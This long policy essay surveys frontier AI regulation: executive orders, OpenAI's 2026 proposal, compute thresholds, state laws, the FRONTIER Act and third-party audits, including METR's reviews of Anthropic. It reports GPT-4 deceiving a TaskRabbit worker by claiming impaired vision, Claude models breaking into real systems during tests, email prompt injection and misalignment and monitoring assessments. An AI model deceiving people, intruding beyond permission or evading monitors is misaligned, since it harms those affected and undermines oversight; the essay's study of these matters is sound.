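Without a statute, American policy on the release of models has come from presidents. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report their training plans, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. At first it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the type of threshold Altman had called the easiest. Developers did not need permission, so the order was closer to registration than to licensing. President Trump revoked it in January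 2025.

Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing before release deals with computer attacks. Officials are to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of models and set the capability threshold at which the order covers a model, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Altman said the order "gets the balance right", but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked for clear criteria for the threshold. The company also wanted a civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to do the testing instead of the National Security Agency. CAISI is part of NIST and already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic by agreement.

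The order creates no mandatory licence. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a law and national security publication, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the result amounts to licensing in practice.

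The argument is convincing about the government's power. A company that has seen a competitor lose two products for nearly three weeks has good reason to submit its next model, even if the order leaves the choice to the company. The arrangement also settles most of the questions that a licensing law would. It covers the most capable models, and the government judges them shortly before release.

The test is the weak point because the process is classified. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. A licensing statute would normally set out what an applicant has to show and how it can appeal against a refusal. Here, companies have to guess what will satisfy officials, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats competitors alike. This arrangement gives more reason to fear capture than the agency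 that Graham wanted, because favouritism is easier to hide when the rules are unpublished.

### OpenAI's position in 2026

In the same week as Trump's order, the company published OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a federal law. It differs from Altman's answer to Kennedy on nearly every point:

| Question | Altman at the hearing, May 2023 | OpenAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
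| What is covered? | Work above a threshold of capability or computing power | The most capable frontier models |
| When is the check? | Before deployment | Before public release, with periodic assessments that also cover internal use |
| Who judges? | A new licensing agency and independent experts | CAISI, private assessors certified by CAISI, and yearly auditors |
| By what test? | Set tests that the model must pass | An evaluation of capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk, with no stated pass mark |
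| What can the judge do? | Withdraw the licence | Recommend safeguards, but not block a release |
| Who pays? | Not stated | Congress funds CAISI, and developers hire their auditors |

The important change is that OpenAI now wants CAISI to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could then release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, for example because it had too few staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also rejects reliance on "a single institutional gatekeeper", which fairly describes the agency Altman had proposed.

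In some respects the company asks for more than before. Testing would be compulsory, which it is not under Trump's order. Outside assessors would examine powerful models inside the company, a measure Altman had not mentioned at the hearing. They would also track recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up the development of better AI. Federal agencies would not use frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Employees who reported dangers would have legal protection, and companies would stay liable for severe harm.

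OpenAI's condition was that Congress override state laws on the same risks once the federal law was in place. The company presents those state laws as the model for the federal one, a process it calls "reverse federalism". Lehane (2026) repeated the argument in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Khan notes that Congress could cancel state laws in a day, while the federal tests that should replace them do not exist yet and may take years to develop. In the meantime, companies would face fewer binding rules than they do now.

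Khan also doubts that the compulsory evaluation would restrain anyone. In her view, an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is closer to a well-funded team of government testers with a duty to publish. Publicity may be enough for moderate risks, since a company would be embarrassed to ignore a clear warning. But if a model could cause a catastrophe, neither embarrassment nor later liability would prevent it. She grants that the risk of censorship is a good reason to deny the government a veto. That same month, Anthropic accepted this risk in a plan that would let the government block a release.

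OpenAI's abandonment of the licence proposal weakens the suspicion that it wanted licences in order to shut out competitors. The 2026 document better fits the other half of Marcus's worry, that regulation would look strict and change little. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop its measurements of self-improvement with the developers, who would also supply much of the data.

Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, which must compete with AI companies for staff. If six frontier models arrived in one quarter and CAISI could finish only four evaluations in time, OpenAI's rule would let the other two go on sale without a completed evaluation.

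## The July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation and the laws that followed

Two months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Anderljung and 23 colleagues published the most detailed regulatory design of the year. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. One lead author, Anton Korinek, had written the blueprint for a federal agency that the Future of Life Institute adopted in April. The group was more cautious about licensing than Altman. They thought that requiring licences for the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger, and they listed what a government should have in place before requiring them.

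### Three problems

Developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do, which the paper calls the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as its developer adds data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Other researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. Surprises also continue after release, as when a user found a nonsense word that made OpenAI's GPT-3 malfunction years after it came out.

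The deployment safety problem is that even a known danger is hard to contain once a model is in use. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send the owner's data to the attacker. And developers often cannot tell good uses from bad ones.

The proliferation problem is that copying a model costs far less than creating one. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training an imitation of ChatGPT on the output of an OpenAI model, although later research found that such imitations fell short of the original. An outside group needed longer to reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and published a similarly capable program about two years after the original was announced. Because nobody can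 recall a model that has spread, Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to start during development.

### Standards, visibility and compliance

The paper's design has three building blocks. The first is a process for writing safety standards, in which AI researchers, ethicists, academics and consumer representatives would all take part. The standards could start as voluntary practices and later become law. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers assess each model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably they can control it, let outside experts examine it, and repeat a lighter assessment about every three months after release. The results would determine how the company could release the model:

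| Result of the assessment | Example | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | Releases it without special restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific papers as well as a person, without new insights of its own | Limits who can get the weights and monitors use, perhaps for 12 months |
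| Severe risk from some uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Adds strict safeguards, such as identity checks on users |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keeps it secure, does not release it and considers deleting it |

This is much more specific than the Future of Life Institute's certificate. It also includes the baseline that the institute left out, since a capability counts as dangerous only if it significantly increases the risk compared with what people could do without the model. But the paper does not specify how confident a developer must be in its safeguards to stay out of the bottom row.

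The second building block is visibility: the regulator knows what developers are doing. It could learn this through voluntary or compulsory reports, audits, and legal protection for whistleblowers. The paper warned that a government office holding such reports would attract spies, so the regulator should collect only what it needs.

The paper's third block is compliance, for which it describes three options of increasing strictness. The first is voluntary certification. The second is a supervisory authority that can investigate companies, publicly name offenders, fine them and, in extreme cases, bar them from the market. The third is a licensing requirement.

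### The case for licensing development

As with drug approval, a company seeking a licence to deploy would have to show that it had met the safety standards before it could release a model widely. Anderljung and colleagues argued that a licence at this stage might come too late to prevent theft or harm from internal use. Deployment also has no clear starting point, because companies often let contractors test a model before the public gets it. Some companies might never release a model, and instead sell only the inventions it produced.

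The paper therefore also suggests a development licence. To get one, a company might have to protect its model weights against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. The paper cites two American precedents. Testing an experimental aircraft requires a special certificate, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register, undergo security checks and accept inspections. The pathogen rules are the better comparison, because the danger begins when a laboratory has the material, whether or not it sells anything.

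### Conditions and limits

The paper proposes licensing only the riskiest AI activities, and only if evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and weaker regulation looked inadequate. It recommends that governments first invest in better tests and recruit people who understand frontier models, since a regulator without expertise is easier for industry to capture. It also suggests subsidies to help small developers comply, and a waiting period before former officials can work for the companies they regulated.

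In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* reported no sign that any released model posed a severe risk to public safety. That has changed, at least for computer attacks. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. The condition about evidence is now easier to meet than the conditions about tests and staff.

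Anderljung and colleagues disagreed about how to define a frontier model. The paper defines it by its possible danger, so someone must judge what a model might be able to do to know whether the rules apply. Some of the authors would have preferred to cover any attempt to exceed existing general capabilities, because a regulator could recognise such an attempt from a company's plans.

The paper also concedes that its proposed system depends on training staying expensive. If millions of people could afford to train a dangerous model, licensing a handful of companies would achieve little, and governments would do better to prepare defences. Companies might move to a country with laxer rules, but they would have less reason to if the rules applied to every model offered to a country's residents. Finally, the paper warns that a government could abuse its power to stop a company from developing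 AI, but it proposes no remedy.

### Compute thresholds

A development licence has to apply before the model exists, so the law needs a criterion that a company can work out in advance. The simplest is a compute threshold, set in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. For most language models, a good estimate of the computation used in training is:

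training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are mostly the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

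That is above 10²⁵, where the European Union's heavier duties begin, but below 10²⁶, the threshold that Anderljung and colleagues gave as an example and several American laws use. Training the same model on about 42 trillion tokens would reach 10²⁶.

A compute threshold is objective, and a company can tell before training whether a model will exceed it. But as Altman had told the senators, a threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the rules would not apply. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as new models score better on standard tests. A threshold can also become too strict. CSIS points out that if models above 10²⁶ FLOP cause no serious incidents, the threshold might reasonably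 rise to 10²⁷.

Two developers can also each stay below the compute threshold but exceed it together. One might publish the weights of a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another might download it and train it with 3 × 10²⁵ more, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. To address this, the paper proposed minimal rules for publishing models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold.

It is hard to find out which models exceed 10²⁶, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used in training. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three, according to CSIS: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true number above 10²⁶ is almost certainly higher than three. Anthropic (2025), for example, described itself as one of the developers that California's law would govern, though none of its models was on the list. A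 regulator that uses a compute threshold therefore depends on companies to report their own training compute, unless cloud providers report their customers' use.

### Are the tools feasible?

In a law review article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues asked whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. They warned that a rule may not fit the harm that prompted it, and that one aim of regulation may conflict with another. The July 2023 paper relies on all four tools, and these concerns apply to some of them more than others.

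Registration is the easiest requirement to meet, since a company can calculate its FLOP and fill in a form. Disclosure can also show whether a model is dangerous, if the company tested it properly and reported the results honestly. But it creates the kind of conflict Guha and colleagues had in mind, because a detailed account of a model's weaknesses helps attackers as well as the public.

Few people have the skills that auditing requires. Anderljung and colleagues described drawing hidden capabilities out of a new model as something of an art, and feared that a shallow audit would give false assurance. Licensing is harder still, because officials need a test to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones. Anderljung and colleagues said such tests should be standardised, objective and strongly indicative of danger, and admitted that the tests of 2023 lacked many of these qualities.

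The feasibility objection is therefore strong against introducing licences in 2023 but weaker against the paper, which put standards and reporting first. The paper's main weakness is that it gives no way to tell when its conditions for licensing have been met, so a government could postpone licences indefinitely by saying that the tests were not ready.

Schuett and Anderljung, who co-wrote the July 2023 paper, later helped to work out how regulation could start without good tests. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends beginning with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. A specific rule, such as an exact protocol for testing a model, is easier to enforce than a principle, but it dates quickly and encourages companies to tick boxes. The proposal depends on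 regulators and third parties watching closely how companies apply the principles. American states have mostly adopted broad duties with much less supervision than the paper recommends.

### State laws

Visibility has gone further into American law than the other two blocks, and no statute requires a licence for a frontier model. These were the main measures in early December 2026:

| Measure | Scope | Outside check | Status |
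|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP that cost at least $100 million to train, and expensive modified versions | Yearly third-party audit | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the main duties for developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | In force since January 2026 |
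| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Optional, with the same disclosure | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers and their outside evaluators | Yearly third-party audit | Approved in 2026 |
| Massachusetts S.3228, section 164 | The most capable models | Independent evaluation every four months | In negotiation between the two chambers |
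| Federal FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with duties that grow with the developer's size | Yearly audit, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | In a House committee |

SB 1047 was the most demanding of the state measures. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and companies that rented out large computing clusters to check who their customers were. CSIS reports that experts thought even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

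A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which is at least as open to that objection, since it uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and adds a revenue test. But it requires much less. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines mainly as incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Before deploying a powerful new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and the law protects whistleblowers.

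Anthropic supported SB 53 and noted that it would formalise what many frontier companies already did. Legal requirements make it harder for a company to abandon its safety practices under competitive pressure. But each company writes its own framework, and the penalties are partly for breaking it, so a company that promises little has little risk of being penalised under that part of the law. Legislators added a requirement for an outside evaluator in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. In September 2026 Newsom ordered the state to consult experts on further oversight of AI and did not rule out a special session of the legislature, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

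New York's RAISE Act started out stricter and ended close to SB 53. Legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition. They also dropped whistleblower protections and a clause on distilled models, which are small models trained on the output of larger ones. CSIS thinks that clause was probably a reaction to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. New York is still stricter than California on incidents, which its law requires developers to report within 72 hours.

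Illinois kept the requirement for an outside audit, making SB 315 the first of these state measures to pass with one. Massachusetts may go further. Its Senate attached AI rules to a $575 million economic development bill on 24 July 2026, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, called the plan an attempt at the most stringent state safeguards in the country. Developers would have to hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risk every four months.

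OpenAI and Google oppose the Massachusetts clause and Anthropic supports it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI told lawmakers to consider a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, and complained of "fragmented oversight" across the country. The complaint is reasonable, because a company may have to meet different deadlines in several states. But companies now release new models every few months, so a yearly audit could come long after a dangerous model is released.

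The clause may not become law. The House passed its version of the bill without rules on frontier AI, and negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July. The bill lapses if they do not agree by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). One negotiator said in early December that lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in conference.

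### The federal FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft law on AI, which they then split into 11 bills, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte introduced the safety rules separately on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those before it:

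- **Frontier developers** have trained a model above the threshold or started to. They must publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it, and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large frontier developers** have had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They must register, publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an auditor every year, and normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.
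- **Very large frontier developers** have had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must also hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, which reports at least every six months.

The bill as introduced gives the compute threshold as "10✖26", evidently a mistake for 10²⁶. Later training counts toward the threshold along with the original run, so the model in the worked example would qualify if its developer added more than 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. The Commerce Department may raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. If algorithms keep improving, the department would need to lower it to cover smaller models that had become dangerous.

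Registration looks a little like licensing, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file. But the bill gives officials no power to refuse a complete statement from a company that has paid the fee.

The outside auditor examines each year whether the company has substantially followed its own framework. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make the payment depend on the result. The licensed outside verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate, which means that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to judge, and the bill includes no method for weighing, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic.

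If a verifier finds that a company's protection against misuse in biology is inadequate, but no catastrophe is near, the bill would give the company 14 days to describe its response and the verifier seven more to give an opinion on it. The Commerce Department would receive the results. The bill would fine a company up to $1 million a day for refusing access or misleading the department. It sets no fine for leaving the inadequate protection in place, although later regulations could require some corrections. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for ways to make companies close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

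If a catastrophe were imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable. Companies could ask for a hearing and challenge a final order in court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison. No other part of the government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit improvised measures like the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, if officials cited such a risk to justify them.

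The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in its main areas, which are disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. The ban would also cover the evaluations proposed in Massachusetts.

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December. By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The existing bill expires with this Congress in early January, and the Democrats will have a majority in both chambers of the next one.

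## Third-party audits of AI companies

Illinois has approved yearly outside audits of frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationally. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Most evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer.

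### Two early designs

Researchers in 2023 could draw on two fairly detailed audit designs. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors, argued for auditors who have no contract with the company they examine, such as academics and journalists. A well-known audit of this kind was *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru did not need the companies' cooperation because they could use the programs as customers.

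A company can end a third-party audit by closing the account the auditor relies on. Facebook did this in 2021 to researchers at New York University who were studying political advertising. Raji and her co-authors therefore wanted vetted auditors to have a legal right of access. They also proposed a national incident-reporting system, to help auditors decide what to investigate, and a board to accredit and supervise auditors.

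Jakob Mökander, Jonas Schuett and two colleagues concentrated on what auditors should examine. In *Auditing large language models* (2023), they divided the work into three layers:

- **Governance audits** examine how the developer is organised, for example who can stop a release.
- **Model audits** test the model itself after pre-training and before customers adapt it.
- **Application audits** examine a product built on the model, including its effects over time.

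Suppose a bank builds a loan adviser on a general-purpose model. If the model auditor finds that the model is poor at arithmetic, the application auditor knows to check the repayments the adviser quotes. The two audit designs complement each other, but neither set a standard that a frontier model would have to meet.

### The first outside tests of GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, its outside experts covered part of the model layer. To test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, the Alignment Research Center connected it to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. The tasks included hiding its traces on a server and planning a phishing attack (deceptive messages meant to steal passwords) against a particular person.

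In one episode GPT-4, with some help from a researcher, asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with impaired vision.

The testers could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities and, like the other outside experts, never had access to the final version. The team later became METR, an independent non-profit that now does some of the most thorough outside reviews of AI companies.

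### How an audit proceeds

Suppose a company claims that criminals cannot use its model to attack a hospital's computers because filters block such requests. To check this, the auditor and the company first agree on which risks and systems to examine. An audit of only the public chatbot could miss an unfiltered version used by the company's engineers, or model weights stored on a poorly guarded server. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to consider the whole company and to state what they left out. In its June progress report, METR (2026) also preferred periodic assessments of a whole company to assessments of one model at release.

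The auditor then needs access to the model. Black-box access only lets an auditor send requests and read the replies. Gray-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes the weights. For the hospital claim, the auditor should also get a version with the filters switched off, to see what a criminal could do if the filters failed. Auditors may have to work in the company's offices or on monitored laptops to prevent leaks. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as in financial auditing.

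Collecting material for an auditor can uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth incident in a set that the first search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

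The auditor should choose the test methods and write down in advance what would count as a failure. The auditor can repeat a sample of the company's own tests and compare the results, or try to get past the filters, for instance by splitting a break-in into harmless-looking requests from several accounts. The company has to promise not to keep the test questions or train on them, because a model that has seen them may give misleading results. The auditor also checks that the tested model is the one customers use.

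Interviews help the auditor find out whether staff follow the written rules. An engineer might say, for example, that managers skipped a security check before the last release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and staff interviews. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

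The company may correct factual errors in the draft findings, but the auditor should record any remaining objections. A critical review can have an effect even without legal force. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. Its tests had become too easy for the models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim. METR published it in May together with an updated version, which anticipated changes to Anthropic's report.

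Brundage and colleagues propose that the full audit report go to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that it is fair. A certificate should lapse when the company makes an important change. If the company relaxed the filters that the hospital auditor had approved, for example, the approval would no longer apply. A yearly or half-yearly review is often enough for matters that change slowly, such as the company's safety culture, while new releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews.

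### Four levels of assurance

A report may be called an "audit" whether the auditor spent three weeks with a chatbot or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an auditor could verify. The cost figures are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
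|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access, safety documents, samples of training logs, interviews across departments | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
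| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

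At AAL-1, the hospital auditor could say only that three weeks of testing had not produced a successful attack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that managers had followed the release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor would also know about every large training run, including those for models the company never sold. An AAL-4 audit would be reliable even if the company were trying hard to cheat.

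The two highest levels were not yet feasible when the paper appeared, and the dates given for them depend on large investments starting soon. The main obstacle is that an auditor must know that nothing important is missing. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To detect a secret training run, an auditor would need complete records of how the company used its chips, and the company must not be able to falsify them.

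Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The cost of audits is a weak objection, since developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious one, because a law that required AAL-2 audits of every developer at once might lead auditors to rush the work and still label it AAL-2.

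Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, and would gain from a larger market for audits, so their estimates of cost and readiness call for some caution. This interest does not undermine the basic idea of the levels, which requires auditors to disclose what they did not check.

### Why it matters who pays

The best-known failure of an auditor is that of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron. Enron hid debts in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit services. Its staff also destroyed Enron documents as the company came under investigation. A court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in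 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

Being paid by the client can distort an auditor's judgement even without bribery. The partner in charge of a large account knows that the client may switch firms after a harsh report. A lenient report mostly harms investors, who did not choose the auditor and may not discover the error for years. The auditor therefore has a reason to decide close calls in the client's favour, and may do so without noticing. With AI, a lenient report could harm people who have never dealt with the company.

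Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of each company's directors instead of its managers. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body supervised by the government, which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and punishes violations. The PCAOB gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies, so a company that dislikes its decisions cannot stop paying.

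Companies still pay their own auditors, however, and inspectors still find many faults. The PCAOB reported that in 39% of the audits it reviewed in its 2024 inspections, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46% the year before. The board deliberately inspects many risky audits, and a poorly supported opinion does not mean the accounts were wrong. Still, supervision seems to make auditors more careful without removing the problem.

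*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, gives more direct evidence from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

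The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of payment alone mattered. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the danger of an AI model. The experiment is still strong evidence that an auditor's incentives affect the findings.

Brundage and colleagues would apply many of the rules for financial auditors to AI. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, people should wait before moving between auditors and developers, and no audit firm should depend heavily on one client. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees may raise doubts about the firm's independence. AI auditors would find it hard to stay under that limit because there are only a few frontier developers. A new body modelled on the PCAOB would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

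They also wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors with money that does not come directly from the audited company. Companies could pay a levy into a common fund, which a regulator or an independent body could use to hire the auditors. If developers with combined annual revenue of $50 billion paid 0.1% of it, the fund would receive $50 million a year, enough for dozens of AAL-2 audits at the estimated price. The harder problem is deciding who controls the fund, which also arises with industry-funded regulators.

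Insurers could also pay for the audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This would suit ordinary harms, such as those caused by a faulty medical chatbot. It is less suitable for catastrophes, because an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, and some insurers want to exclude AI from their policies altogether.

If a company decides who sees its next model, even an auditor that takes no fee may soften a report to keep its access. A legal right of access, like the one Raji's group proposed, would address this better than changing how auditors are paid.

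### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence on how audits work in practice comes from METR. In February and March 2026, it assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. The companies let METR publish nearly everything that mattered to its conclusions, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

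Its next reviews concerned Anthropic alone. In August the company published a long assessment of its own models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). One section dealt with misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument ran roughly as follows:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is likely to do little harm.
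3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment that remains.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

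The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusions, but not whether the evidence was accurate or complete. They did not test the models themselves, so the review arguably fell short of AAL-1. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, a veto weakens a favourable review, because readers cannot know whether the company has suppressed a worse one.

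Anthropic had meanwhile promised evaluators better terms. On 15 October it announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should not own shares in the company. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

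METR published its first results with this kind of access on 5 November. It had examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question that an outsider could hardly answer without such access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

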